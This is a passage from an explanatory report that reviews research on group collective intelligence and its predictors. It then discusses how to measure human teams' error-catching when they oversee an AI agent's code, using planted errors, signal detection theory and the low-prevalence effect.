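It is harder to tell whether differences in effort explain the correlations between tasks. In the pooled data of Riedl and colleagues, tasks correlated at 0.27 on average across 1,356 groups. If the tasks were otherwise unrelated, it would take about 34 groups as idle as the one in the example to produce that correlation. Researchers could check this by leaving out the lowest-scoring groups, but smaller differences in motivation would remain. Those differences aren't necessarily a flaw, since a team that always tries hard is worth having, but volunteers' effort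 in a one-hour experiment may be a poor predictor of how hard they would work at a paid job.

The reply fits Woolley's data on ability better than Bates and Gupta's. Members' IQ explained very little of c in the 2010 studies, so it can't have produced most of the correlations unless the IQ tests were very poor. In Bates and Gupta's studies, members' IQ explained nearly all of it.

### Why results depend on who ran the study

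One possible reason is bias. Researchers choose which tasks to use, how to score them and how many factors to keep, and both supporters and critics of c may make choices that favour their own view. But the two sides' studies also differ in other ways.

No study in the 2021 review repeated the original studies exactly. Woolley's collaborators usually gave groups five to 11 tasks, while independent researchers used three to five, often different ones. Fewer tasks give a noisier score. If tasks correlate at 0.28 on average, the total score from three tasks has a reliability of about 0.54, compared with 0.76 for eight.

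The independent samples were also smaller, with an average of 50 groups compared with 84. Rowe and colleagues calculated that about 80% of all the samples had too few groups to detect a correlation of 0.26 at least four times out of five. All four samples that were large enough came from Woolley's collaborators. Small sample size matters most for the claim that c predicts later performance, which was tested in only one independent sample. It can't explain why Barlow and Dennis found an average correlation slightly below zero.

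The pooled analysis by Riedl and colleagues is much larger but doesn't help answer this question. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that the analysis included only studies by Riedl's team, all of which used the same online set of tasks. It left out other researchers' published work, most of which disagreed with it. About half of the 22 studies were unpublished, which is some reassurance that the team wasn't reporting only its successes.

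### Tasks with right answers

In *Task structure as a boundary condition for collective intelligence*, Graf-Drasch, Gimpel and colleagues (2021) proposed that the results depend on the kind of task. Barlow and Dennis, who had earlier blamed text chat, were co-authors. A well-structured task, such as copying out a text, has a verifiable solution and a dependable way of reaching it. An ill-structured task, such as judging a moral dilemma, has no predetermined solution or procedure. The researchers compared 21 samples and concluded that groups have a single general ability across well-structured tasks, but several separate abilities across ill-structured ones.

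Gimpel, Lahmer and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Facilitation of Group Work to Gain Predictable Performance*, list the samples and how many tasks of each kind they used. The pattern is very neat:

| Share of tasks that were well-structured | Samples | Samples with a general factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 11 | 11 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% or less | 6 | 0 |

Woolley's collaborators collected at least eight of the 11 samples in the top row and none of the six in the bottom row. The table would therefore look much the same if the results depended on the research team instead of the kind of task.

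The four samples in the middle row are therefore the most informative. Gimpel and Graf-Drasch collected them, with 50 groups in each and the same mix of tasks. Two showed a general factor and two didn't, so something other than the mix of tasks must explain the difference. So researchers outside Woolley's circle have sometimes found the factor, in samples that the 2021 review didn't include.

The bottom row also combines different kinds of failure. Three of its six samples are from Bates and Gupta, who found that every pair of tasks correlated positively. Those groups had a general factor, and the dispute was about its cause.

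Deciding which tasks are well-structured isn't easy. One task Gimpel and colleagues used was to list words that begin with L and have E as their second-to-last letter. They call it ill-structured because it has many possible answers, although anyone with a dictionary can check each one.

In the experiment with coordination software, all 129 groups did the same tasks. But the list classifies all of the tasks as well-structured for the groups that showed a general factor, and none of them as well-structured for the groups that didn't. Gimpel and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the software changed the structure of the tasks. If it didn't, this experiment doesn't fit the pattern.

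In an earlier analysis, three of the same researchers (Graf and colleagues) estimated that the average correlation between different types of task was 0.001, even though nearly all the correlations in the original studies are positive. Their estimate adjusts for whether groups worked face to face or online, which probably removed most of the correlation.

Gimpel and colleagues' own experiment modestly supports the idea that the effect of intelligence depends on the task. Sixty-four groups of three did four tasks, communicating by text chat. Groups with more intelligent members did better at copying out a text, but not significantly better at listing words or judging moral dilemmas. On a number-estimation task, intelligence seemed to help only in groups that received advice on how to work together, and even that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Such differences could help explain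 why Bates and Gupta found a large effect of intelligence and Woolley found a small one.

A less subjective way of comparing tasks would make it easier to tell whether two studies disagree because they used different tasks. *The Task Space* uses a common set of numerical dimensions to describe 102 tasks from studies of teams, so that others can calculate how similar any two tasks are.

If the distinction does hold, it matters for oversight because only some audits have right answers. Programmers can verify that a calculation is wrong by running the code, but whether an AI system's choice of job candidates is unfair may be a matter of judgement. A general test might then give some indication of how well a team would check calculations, but very little of how well it would judge fairness.

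### Two factors in 29 groups

Rowe, Hattie and Munro found two factors instead of one. They gave 85 Australian students, in 29 groups, two vocabulary tests, a set of matrices, a brainstorming task, and questions about a short film they had just watched. Their results fitted a distinction that psychologists often make in individuals between crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

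With only 29 groups, this is weak evidence for any particular number of factors. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a correlation as large as 0.52, the correlation found for checkers in 2010. Two vocabulary tests are also bound to share something that brainstorming doesn't. All the students had passed a fluency check, but about 84% were born overseas, so some groups may have done better on both tests because their members knew more English words.

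The groups' scores and the members' individual intelligence both correlated with marks for group assignments at university (0.40 to 0.47). But the researchers formed the groups for the experiment, so the students had probably done those assignments with other people. If so, the result suggests that capable students do well in whichever group they join, and it isn't evidence that a particular group has an ability of its own.

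The sample also appears to be the same 29 groups as in the 2021 review, so it doesn't add another independent failure. Woolley has moved in a similar direction with her hierarchical model, though it keeps a general ability at the top.

### What the record supports

Independent researchers have also found that groups that do well on one task tend to do slightly better on others, at least when many of the tasks have right answers. They haven't shown that this tendency is separate from members' intelligence, or that it predicts how well a group will do at a different task later. So far, the evidence for both of those claims comes almost entirely from studies by Woolley and her collaborators.

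A convincing test would need about 114 groups, or 342 people if they work in threes, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26. It would need more groups to show that c predicts performance better than IQ does. Researchers with no stake in the result would have to choose the tasks and the analysis in advance, test every member's intelligence, and bring the same groups back weeks later to do a different kind of work. None of the seven independent samples in the 2021 review comes close to meeting these requirements.

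## What predicts how well a group performs?

If some groups are better than others at many tasks, a manager would want to know why. Testing a whole team takes an hour or more and can only happen once the team exists. Looking for people with the right traits, or changing how a team works together, might be easier.

In their 2010 studies, Woolley and colleagues found several such traits that correlated with the general factor, c. The table gives each correlation with its plausible range. The p-values, which show how often chance alone would produce a correlation at least as large, imply roughly how many groups each figure is based on.

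| Measure | Correlation with c | Groups | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in members' number of speaking turns | −0.41 | about 40 | −0.64 to −0.11 |
| Members' average social perceptiveness | 0.26 | about 135 | 0.10 to 0.41 |
| Share of women | 0.23 | about 135 | 0.06 to 0.38 |
| Intelligence of the most intelligent member | 0.19 | about 190 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 | about 190 | 0.01 to 0.29 |

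Social perceptiveness is skill at reading other people's mental states or emotions. The correlation for speaking turns is negative because groups in which a few people dominated the conversation had lower c. That correlation is based on far fewer groups than the others because only some groups wore the badges that recorded who was speaking.

The ranges in the table overlap too much to rank social skills above intelligence. Even the gap between 0.26 for perceptiveness and 0.15 for average intelligence could easily be due to chance. All five correlations are also modest. Perceptiveness, for example, accounts for only about 7% of the variance in c.

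Some of these measures also overlap, so the researchers entered speaking turns, perceptiveness and the share of women into one regression. Each predictor's coefficient, β, is the number of standard deviations the predicted score rises when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The three had similar predictive power, but only perceptiveness reached statistical significance, and only barely (β = 0.33, p = 0.05). The analysis could include only the groups with badges, so it had little chance of detecting anything but a large effect. The result is therefore weak evidence that perceptiveness predicts performance and hardly any evidence that the other two don't.

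Group cohesion, satisfaction and motivation did not predict c. The motivation result is weak evidence that c reflects more than whether a group tried, though this depends on how well the researchers measured motivation.

### Reading emotions from eyes

The 2010 studies measured perceptiveness with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. It has 36 photographs, each showing only a person's eyes, and the test-taker chooses which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. For example, the choice might be between shame, guilt, curiosity and desire. Someone who guessed every time would get about nine right. In the 2014 study by Engel and colleagues, people averaged about 25.

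*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that found three weaknesses in the test. Its internal consistency is often low, so people who do well on some photographs don't reliably do well on the rest. It often has a ceiling effect, so it can't distinguish people who are good at reading emotions from those who are very good. It also measures a mixture of things, including empathy and vocabulary.

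The test's low consistency can't explain why it predicts c, since noise usually weakens a correlation. The test's ceiling doesn't seem to have mattered much in the 2014 study either, because the average score was about two standard deviations below the maximum.

Vocabulary is a bigger problem because it could produce a link that has nothing to do with emotions. A person who doesn't know one of the four words will find the question harder, however well they read faces. They may also struggle to unscramble English words or type out an English text, two of the group tasks in 2014. Woolley says that as studies included more people whose first language wasn't English, it became clear that group test tasks relying too heavily on English could underestimate a group's ability, and non-verbal tasks became a higher priority.

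Engel and colleagues reported the strongest results for the Eyes test. Members' average score on the test correlated with c at 0.53 in face-to-face groups and 0.55 in text-chat groups, about twice the 2010 figure. The online result is surprising because members couldn't see each other's eyes. The researchers concluded that the test measures a broader ability to work out what other people are thinking, which also helps people "read between the lines" of a text message.

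This is possible, but the online result fits the vocabulary explanation at least as well, because groups that communicate by typing can't see faces and depend more on language. The main analyses accounted for how much members communicated and how evenly, but not for their intelligence or vocabulary. Participants also took the Eyes test after an hour of group tasks, so people who had lost interest may have done badly at both. Leaving out the two groups with the lowest Eyes scores reduced the correlations only slightly, to 0.47 and 0.48, so the result wasn't due to a couple of careless groups.

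The paper's title says that the test predicts c "equally well" online and face to face, but the samples are too small to establish that. The plausible range for the correlation is about 0.22 to 0.74 face to face and 0.27 to 0.74 online. When the researchers controlled for the amount and spread of communication, perceptiveness remained a significant predictor online (β = 0.38) but not face to face (β = 0.26). The face-to-face analysis appears to include only about 25 groups, so the lack of significance there may just reflect a lack of data.

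Independent researchers have found less support for perceptiveness as a predictor. Bates and Gupta found no significant link between it and c, and neither did Rowe and colleagues in their 29 groups. In Barlow and Dennis's online groups, the relationship between perceptiveness and performance varied by task.

### A test with 105 pairs

Blanchard and colleagues replaced the Eyes test with one that uses composite photographs, in which the top half of a face shows one emotion and the bottom half another, such as anger above and happiness below. The test-taker names the emotion in one half, choosing from the same six words each time: sadness, disgust, fear, happiness, anger and surprise. Vocabulary should matter much less on this test, which had good reliability in earlier research (0.81).

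The participants were 210 psychology students in Australia, whom the researchers paired at random. Most pairs had never met. The two members sat next to each other at separate computers and had to agree on each joint answer. Three tasks, all with right answers, defined the pairs' collective intelligence:

- choosing the DVD player that best matched a customer's preferences
- solving sums with a tempting wrong answer, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball (the ball costs 5 cents, not 10)
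- solving matrices, as in the 2010 studies

A fourth task, a geography quiz, was so inconsistent that the researchers dropped it.

Pairs got 80% of the matrices right, compared with 69% for their members working alone, and 70% of the sums, compared with 48%. Part of the improvement on the sums may come from having a second try, because each pair discussed a question just after both members had answered it alone. A second try can't explain the improvement on the matrices, because pairs and individuals worked on different ones.

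The researchers then added predictors in three stages. These are the results for the main ones:

| Predictor | β at the first stage | β with all predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | not yet included | 0.33 |
| Members' average confidence | not yet included | 0.32 |
| Members' average social perceptiveness | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Inequality of turn-taking | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |

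All the predictors, including working memory, personality and gender, accounted for 60% of the variance in the pairs' scores. Intelligence and confidence added 25 percentage points of this. Including them also removed much of the apparent effect of perceptiveness, which suggests that people who are good at reading emotions are often good at reasoning too, or more confident. But perceptiveness was still a significant predictor. This is the best support for it from outside Woolley's circle, because it doesn't depend on the Eyes test and accounts for intelligence.

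However, the comparison gave intelligence an advantage over perceptiveness. The study measured individual intelligence only by each person's score on the 18 odd-numbered matrices, which they did alone. Each pair then did the 18 even-numbered ones, which counted towards its collective intelligence. Someone who was good at matrices would therefore raise both scores, even if they were no better at anything else. A different intelligence test would have made the comparison fairer. The gap between 0.33 and 0.22 is also small enough to be chance in a sample of 105 pairs.

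The result for confidence is also hard to interpret. The researchers asked people how sure they were of each answer on the matrices. People who solve more of these puzzles tend to be surer of their answers, and in the pairs' joint matrix answers, accuracy and confidence correlated at 0.68. A confidence score may therefore reflect some of the ability that a short reasoning test misses. However, Blanchard and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which working together increased errors most among overconfident pairs.

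Pairs may also work differently from groups of three or five. A pair has no majority to outvote a lone dissenter, and nobody can sit back while the other two talk. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that reasoning ability may matter more in pairs because they have less to coordinate. The study's analysis plan was not registered in advance, which is another reason to repeat it with larger groups.

### When members' intelligence matters

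Woolley's first study gives some support to the idea that intelligence matters more for puzzles than for negotiation. The intelligence of a group's most intelligent member correlated at 0.33 with the group's score on the matrices, but at −0.04 with its score on planning the shopping trip.

Engel and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research. If the group can adopt its best member's answer, that member's ability predicts the result. If everyone has to cooperate closely, the weakest member matters most, because that person slows down the rest. If members do separate parts and then combine them, their average ability matters most. Average ability would also matter most for the three programmers with 200 code changes if they split the changes between them, since only one person would look at each change.

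Engel and colleagues also cite a correlation of just 0.14 between average ability and performance in real workplaces. They think ability matters less there because it doesn't predict how well teams do many parts of their work. The correlation may also be weak because employers have screened out the least able candidates, which leaves smaller differences in ability.

Personality has received less attention. Engel and colleagues found no significant correlation between c and a general measure of personality. Rowe and colleagues found a moderate link with conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, hard-working and responsible, but their sample was small. They cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.14 between members' average conscientiousness and group performance.

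### The share of women

Woolley and colleagues attributed the link between c and the share of women largely to perceptiveness. Women did better than men on the Eyes test, so groups with more women had higher average scores, and these scores statistically mediated the link. In 2014, Engel and colleagues found the same pattern in their online groups, where the share of women correlated with c at 0.41. The correlation in the face-to-face groups was 0.20, which wasn't significant. In the pooled analysis of 22 studies, Riedl and colleagues again found that perceptiveness mediated the link.

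Blanchard and colleagues found that pairs with more women tended to be more perceptive, which was associated with a higher joint score (an indirect effect of 0.21). But among pairs that matched on perceptiveness and the other predictors, those with more women scored lower (a direct effect of −0.54). The combined effect was −0.33, with a plausible range of −0.69 to 0.06, so it may have been zero. The researchers suggest that their tasks tested skills on which men have a small average advantage, such as arithmetic.

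The share of women in a group doesn't have a fixed effect on performance. It seems to stand in for skills that differ slightly between men and women on average, and its effect depends on which of those skills the task requires. Someone choosing a team for those skills would learn more by measuring them directly.

Other kinds of variety may also matter. According to Woolley, groups whose members think in moderately different ways, for example in words or in images, have the highest c. Groups with very large differences can struggle to agree on an approach. She also reports a study in which pairs of people from different ethnic backgrounds had higher c. These findings come mostly from Woolley and her colleagues, and fewer researchers have tried to repeat them.

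### Who does the talking

The largest correlation in Woolley and colleagues' original 2010 table is for speaking turns, but later studies of the same question measured different things. Engel and colleagues measured how unevenly members shared the speaking time in face-to-face groups and the typed words in online groups. This unevenness correlated with c at −0.30 face to face and −0.41 online, though the first figure isn't significant on the usual two-sided test with 32 groups. In both settings, unevenness did not add significantly to what perceptiveness and the total amount of communication already predicted.

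The amount of communication was a stronger predictor, with correlations of 0.52 face to face and 0.47 online. Discussion may improve a group's work, but it is also possible that people interested in a task both talk more about it and do it better.

Turn-taking didn't predict performance in Blanchard and colleagues' pairs, but it is an odd measure for a pair, because if a turn lasts until the other person speaks, the partners' turn counts can never differ by more than one. The differences in this study were typically far larger, so the researchers must have counted consecutive stretches of one person's speech as separate turns. A high inequality score could therefore mean that one partner dominated or only paused more often.

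Blanchard and colleagues identified a cluster of 33 pairs that performed much better together than their members' individual scores would suggest. These pairs had more uneven turn-taking than the 57 pairs in the lowest-scoring cluster. The researchers think the more able partner may have taken the lead, but they didn't test whether the person who talked more was the more able one. Neither Bates and Gupta nor Rowe and colleagues found a significant link between turn-taking and c in larger groups.

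#### Matching voices

*Speaking out of turn* (Tomprou, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which Woolley co-wrote, compared pairs who worked together remotely with and without video. Pairs without video were better at synchronising their speaking turns and their vocal cues, such as pitch and loudness, and pairs that synchronised these had higher c. In an earlier study that Woolley describes, pairs whose facial expressions matched more closely also had higher c.

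Switching video off helped pairs coordinate their voices but made no difference to their c on average. Video may have some other benefit that makes up for the loss of vocal synchrony. Or synchrony may be mostly a sign that two people are working well together, rather than a cause of it.

#### Would equal turns help?

The same doubt applies to turn-taking. Suppose one of the three programmers has stopped paying attention and another doesn't understand the code. The third does nearly all the talking, and the team misses many faults. The uneven conversation and the low catch rate have the same cause. Making the other two speak more wouldn't teach them the code, and it might do harm by taking time away from the only person who can recognise the faults.

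In another team, a senior programmer talks over a colleague who has noticed a security hole. Here the uneven conversation does cause the team to miss the hole, and a rule giving everyone a turn to speak could prevent that. Both teams would contribute to a negative correlation between uneven speaking turns and performance, so we can't tell from the correlation which kind of team is more common.

Woolley and colleagues, Engel and colleagues, and Blanchard and colleagues only observed how people talked. To find out whether more even turn-taking makes groups perform better, researchers would have to randomly assign some groups to a rule that evens out turns and compare them with groups that talk as they like.

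### How a group goes about its work

In the largest attempt to rank the predictors of c, a pooled analysis, Riedl and colleagues found that the strongest was how a group collaborates, followed by members' individual skill and then the group's make-up. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) adds that collaboration was about twice as important as individual skill, and that other important predictors were perceptiveness, the share of women, the spread of ages and group size.

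Social perceptiveness does less well in this ranking than in the 2010 results, because individual skill now comes ahead of it. Individual skill here means how well each member can do the tasks alone, which isn't quite the same as IQ. Woolley argues that perceptiveness matters because it leads people to collaborate better. If so, it could be useful despite ranking lower.

Woolley divides collaboration into effort, strategy and the matching of jobs to members' skills. In her hierarchical model, these are the observable signs of collective reasoning, attention and memory. The researchers calculate how well a group collaborated from an online platform's records of what each member did during the group test. The measures of collaboration therefore seem to come from the same tasks that define c.

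This makes the top ranking much less impressive. In the typing task, for example, a group scores points for copying text. If the researchers measure effort by how much members type, effort and score are almost the same thing, so they are bound to correlate. Individual skill lacks this advantage because it reflects what people can do on their own. Collaboration may still be the most important influence, but a fair comparison would measure it on one set of tasks and use it to predict performance on another.

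*Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (Nguyen, Woolley and Gonzalez, 2025) studied 34 teams of four in an online search-and-rescue game. The researchers calculated collective intelligence from how far players travelled, how much time they spent on jobs specific to their role, and what proportion of the possible tasks they completed, rather than from a varied set of tasks. This measure correlated at 0.46 with the team's score, which depended on how many victims the team rescued in the same five-minute mission. The two measures overlap because completing tasks and rescuing victims are largely the same thing, so the correlation doesn't show that collective intelligence predicts performance.

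Even a perfect measure of collaboration would help little in choosing a team, because nobody can observe how people work together until they have done so. It would help more in improving an existing team, if changing how people collaborate improves their results. Woolley describes an experiment in which software showed members how much effort each was making compared with the others. This raised the groups' c, especially when members were low in conscientiousness. The experiment is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed how the groups worked, but more effort on the test tasks would be enough to produce the result.

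Woolley also reports that the balance between collaboration and individual skill varied from task to task in the pooled data. She suggests that studies that found a large effect of individual ability had used too many tasks that depend on it, which would help explain why her results differ from those of Blanchard and colleagues. If the balance varies by task, neither set of results can be applied to error-checking without knowing how much of the work people do alone. Individual skill may matter most when reviewers each read their own share of the code, while how members discuss the question may matter more when a team has to agree on whether a hiring system is unfair.

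### How each predictor has fared

In this table, the figures are correlations with c unless marked β.

| Predictor | First result | Later results | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social perceptiveness | 0.26 in 2010 | 0.53 and 0.55 in 2014; β = 0.22 in pairs with a different test; not significant in two independent studies of larger groups | The Eyes test partly measures vocabulary |
| Evenness of talk | −0.41 for uneven speaking turns in 2010 | −0.30 and −0.41 for uneven speaking time or words in 2014; not significant in three independent studies | Studies measure different things, and the cause is unclear |
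| Amount of communication | 0.52 face to face and 0.47 online in 2014 | Little follow-up | Interested groups may both talk more and perform better |
| Share of women | 0.23 in 2010 | 0.20 and 0.41 in 2014; a significant predictor in the pooled data; no clear overall effect in pairs | Stands in for skills that researchers can measure directly |
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 in 2010 | Nearly all of c in Bates and Gupta's studies; β = 0.33 in pairs | Depends heavily on the tasks, and the study of pairs used the same kind of puzzle on both sides |
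| Members' confidence | β = 0.32 in pairs in 2025 | No follow-up yet | Overlaps with ability, and overconfidence can increase errors |
| Vocal synchrony | Higher c in pairs with more synchrony in 2021 | Little follow-up | Switching off video increased synchrony but not average c |
| Quality of collaboration | The strongest predictor in the pooled data in 2021 | Feedback on effort raised c in one experiment | Seems to come from the same tasks that define c |

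## How can a team's error-catching be measured directly?

Traits such as social perceptiveness are at best indirect signs of how well a team will find errors. A manager can get direct evidence by hiding known errors in the work the team checks and counting how many the team reports. Many airports already test baggage screeners this way, and a company could do the same with the three programmers who check an AI agent's code.

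### Running a planted-error test

The company first has to decide which errors to plant. Its own record of faults that have caused trouble is a good guide, because people who are good at spotting wrong calculations may be poor at spotting security holes. Suppose it chooses security holes, wrong calculations, deleted safety checks and duplicated code, and prepares ten errors of each type, some obvious and some subtle.

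Someone outside the team then inserts each error into an otherwise sound change. A second expert should confirm that it is an error and that reviewers could notice it from the material they have. For example, if the error is a function that duplicates one in a file the reviewers can't open, the test measures their access rather than their skill. The company also needs a private list of the planted errors so it can remove them before the code reaches customers.

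The programmers shouldn't know which changes contain planted errors, or how many there are. It is fair to tell them that tests happen, but they will probably read more carefully than usual if they know when. Spreading the errors thinly over several weeks of ordinary work makes this less likely.

A team should score a hit only if it identifies the planted error. Programmers who reject a change because of a badly named variable haven't found the security hole in the same file. False alarms are harder to count. A change without a planted error may contain a real one, so somebody has to investigate each report before calling it false. The score should be based on the team's final report, since an error that one member noticed but didn't mention still gets through. Interviewing the members separately afterwards can show how many errors the team missed this way.

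### Separating skill from suspicion

Suppose Team A finds 70% of the errors in the test and raises false alarms on 10% of the sound changes, while Team B finds 85% of the errors but raises false alarms on 30% of the sound changes. Team B has the higher catch rate, but it also flags more changes overall, both flawed and sound.

Sensitivity, or d′, separates the two explanations. The idea is that every change leaves a reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty changes usually arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but there is some overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of change, and both curves have the same width, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The reviewer reports every change that exceeds some threshold of suspicion. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged. The formula is:

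d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who reports sound changes as often as faulty ones has a d′ of 0.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 70% | 10% | 0.52 | −1.28 | 1.81 |
| Team B | 85% | 30% | 1.04 | −0.52 | 1.56 |

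Team A is better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. If it lowered its threshold until it raised false alarms on 30% of the sound changes, as Team B does, it would find 90% of the errors, compared with Team B's 85%.

A manager might still prefer Team B's results. In a batch of 200 changes with 20 faults, Team B would find 17 and Team A 14, but Team B would raise 54 false alarms and Team A only 18. Team B would therefore raise 12 extra false alarms for each of its three extra catches. That is too many if the faults are spelling mistakes on a website, but well worth accepting if they could expose patients' records. In the second case, the manager could also ask Team A to report more of its doubts.

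The formula fails if a team finds every error or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half an item to the counts. The formula also requires work that divides naturally into items. A reviewer who reads one long report could object to any sentence in it, so the false-alarm rate depends on how the tester divides up the report.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply this approach, known as signal detection theory, to people who oversee AI. They treat inaccurate and unfair outputs as signals for the overseer to detect, and give examples of how the task, the AI system and the person can affect both sensitivity and the general readiness to raise an alarm. The distinction matters to a manager choosing a remedy, because a course on security might raise the programmers' d′, while a threat to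 punish misses might only make them report more. When the signal is unfairness, as in the hiring example, the organisation first has to choose a standard of fairness.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied the theory in two online experiments that measured how well people validated information an AI system had helped to extract. Both the information people received beforehand and the design of what they saw during the task affected how well they detected errors.

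### How many planted errors are enough?

If the programmers find 28 of 40 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. Catch rates for each type of error are even less certain. If a team finds seven of ten planted security holes, its true catch rate for security holes could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

Comparing two teams takes far more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates p₁ and p₂, each team needs roughly this many:

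n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 70% and 80%, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 errors per team. If the company plants ten errors in each weekly batch, the test will take 29 weeks, and by then the AI agent and perhaps the team will have changed. Larger differences take far fewer errors to detect. Telling a team that catches 60% of errors from one that catches 80% takes about 80 per team, so a planted-error test is better for identifying a weak team than for ranking several good ones.

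Giving both teams the same errors can reduce the number needed to compare them. If the teams get different results on only a fifth of the errors, about 155 are enough to distinguish a 70% catch rate from an 80% one. But the teams then can't discuss what they found with each other.

Differences in d′ can be even harder to establish. Teams A and B differ by about 0.25, and reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 600 planted errors and 5,400 sound changes for each team. All these figures assume that the errors are unrelated. Forty variations on ten basic mistakes provide less information than forty unrelated errors.

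### Estimating how many real errors remain

A planted-error test can also show roughly how many real errors a team has missed. If the team finds 70% of the planted errors and 14 real ones, the batch probably had about 20 real errors, so about six remain. This works only if the real errors are about as easy to find as the planted ones.

Another method, capture–recapture, needs no planted errors. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch has marks. In software inspection, two reviewers working separately take the place of the two catches.

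Suppose Anna finds 20 errors in a batch, Ben finds 15, and ten of these are the same. Ben found half of Anna's errors, so his catch rate seems to be about 50%. If he also found half of all the errors, his 15 imply a total of 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain. With such small numbers the true total could plausibly be as high as 36, even if the method's assumptions hold.

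The main assumption is that the errors Anna found are no easier for Ben to find than the rest. Suppose instead that the batch contains 50 errors, 20 easy and 30 hard, and that Anna and Ben each find 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average they find 19 each, with about 13 in common, so the estimated total is 19 × 19 / 13, or about 28. This is 22 too low because their agreement on the easy errors makes their checking look more thorough than it was. Errors that neither could have recognised don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

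People who check the same work tend to miss the same errors, so it is usually safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. But it can also be too high. If Anna looks mainly for security holes and Ben for wrong calculations, they will share few findings even if they miss very little.

### When errors are rare

A test that contains many errors may exaggerate how well a team does in ordinary work, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists have studied this low-prevalence effect mostly in visual searches, such as looking for tumours or weapons in X-ray images. Breast cancer screening, for example, finds only three to five cancers per 1,000 cases, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024).

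Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rarer can alone raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

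Caruso and colleagues say that earlier studies consistently attribute the effect mainly to the threshold, not to d′. People who rarely see a target demand more evidence before they report one, and may also stop searching sooner. If Team A became cautious enough to cut its false alarms from 10% to 2% while its d′ stayed at 1.8, its catch rate would fall from 70% to about 40%.

Lapses of attention may also cause misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. They studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. If they are right, asking people to report more of their doubts won't help much, because people who aren't paying attention won't have doubts to report.

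Reading code isn't much like scanning a picture, so the size of the effect in AI oversight is uncertain. But it makes it harder to choose how common planted errors should be in a test. If they make up 10% of the changes, a test with 290 errors needs 2,900 changes. If they make up 1%, in line with a very reliable AI agent, it needs 29,000. The shorter test is far more practical, but people tend to be more alert when errors are more common.

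A test that tells reviewers after every item whether they were right may produce different behaviour from ordinary work, where they seldom get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting road hazards in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people learned whether each answer was right. Repeatedly learning that they were right about safe scenes may teach people that hazards are rare.

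### Errors that look planted

Threats are rare in real bags, so airports use threat image projection to show screeners more of them and measure how many they catch. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was a fake. The system records the share of fakes each screener finds. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

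The method works only if the fakes look real, and often they don't. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. Some showed a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others showed one in an implausible hiding place, such as on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images where the fake was among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it was in a bag.

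These figures probably overstate how many fakes screeners recognise at work. The raters knew that every image contained a fake, had learned about the possible flaws beforehand and could press a button to outline the weapon. When they rated whole images, they judged only 14% of them to be artificial.

Even so, screeners who learn to spot unrealistic fakes could score well without being good at finding real bombs. Screeners at this airport found 88% of the fakes, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different kinds of test, so easy fakes may not explain the gap, but a high score on planted threats doesn't guarantee a high catch rate elsewhere. The airport score also counts only hits, so screeners could raise it by stopping more bags.

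Reviewers might also be able to tell which errors in AI-written code were planted, for example if a person wrote them in a style that the AI agent never uses. The company could instead plant real AI errors from its records. These would look authentic, but somebody has already found all of them, and errors that nobody has found may be harder to catch.

Planted errors can also change the ability they are supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 extra trials with feedback on each. For some students all the extra trials contained a T, and for the others half did. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

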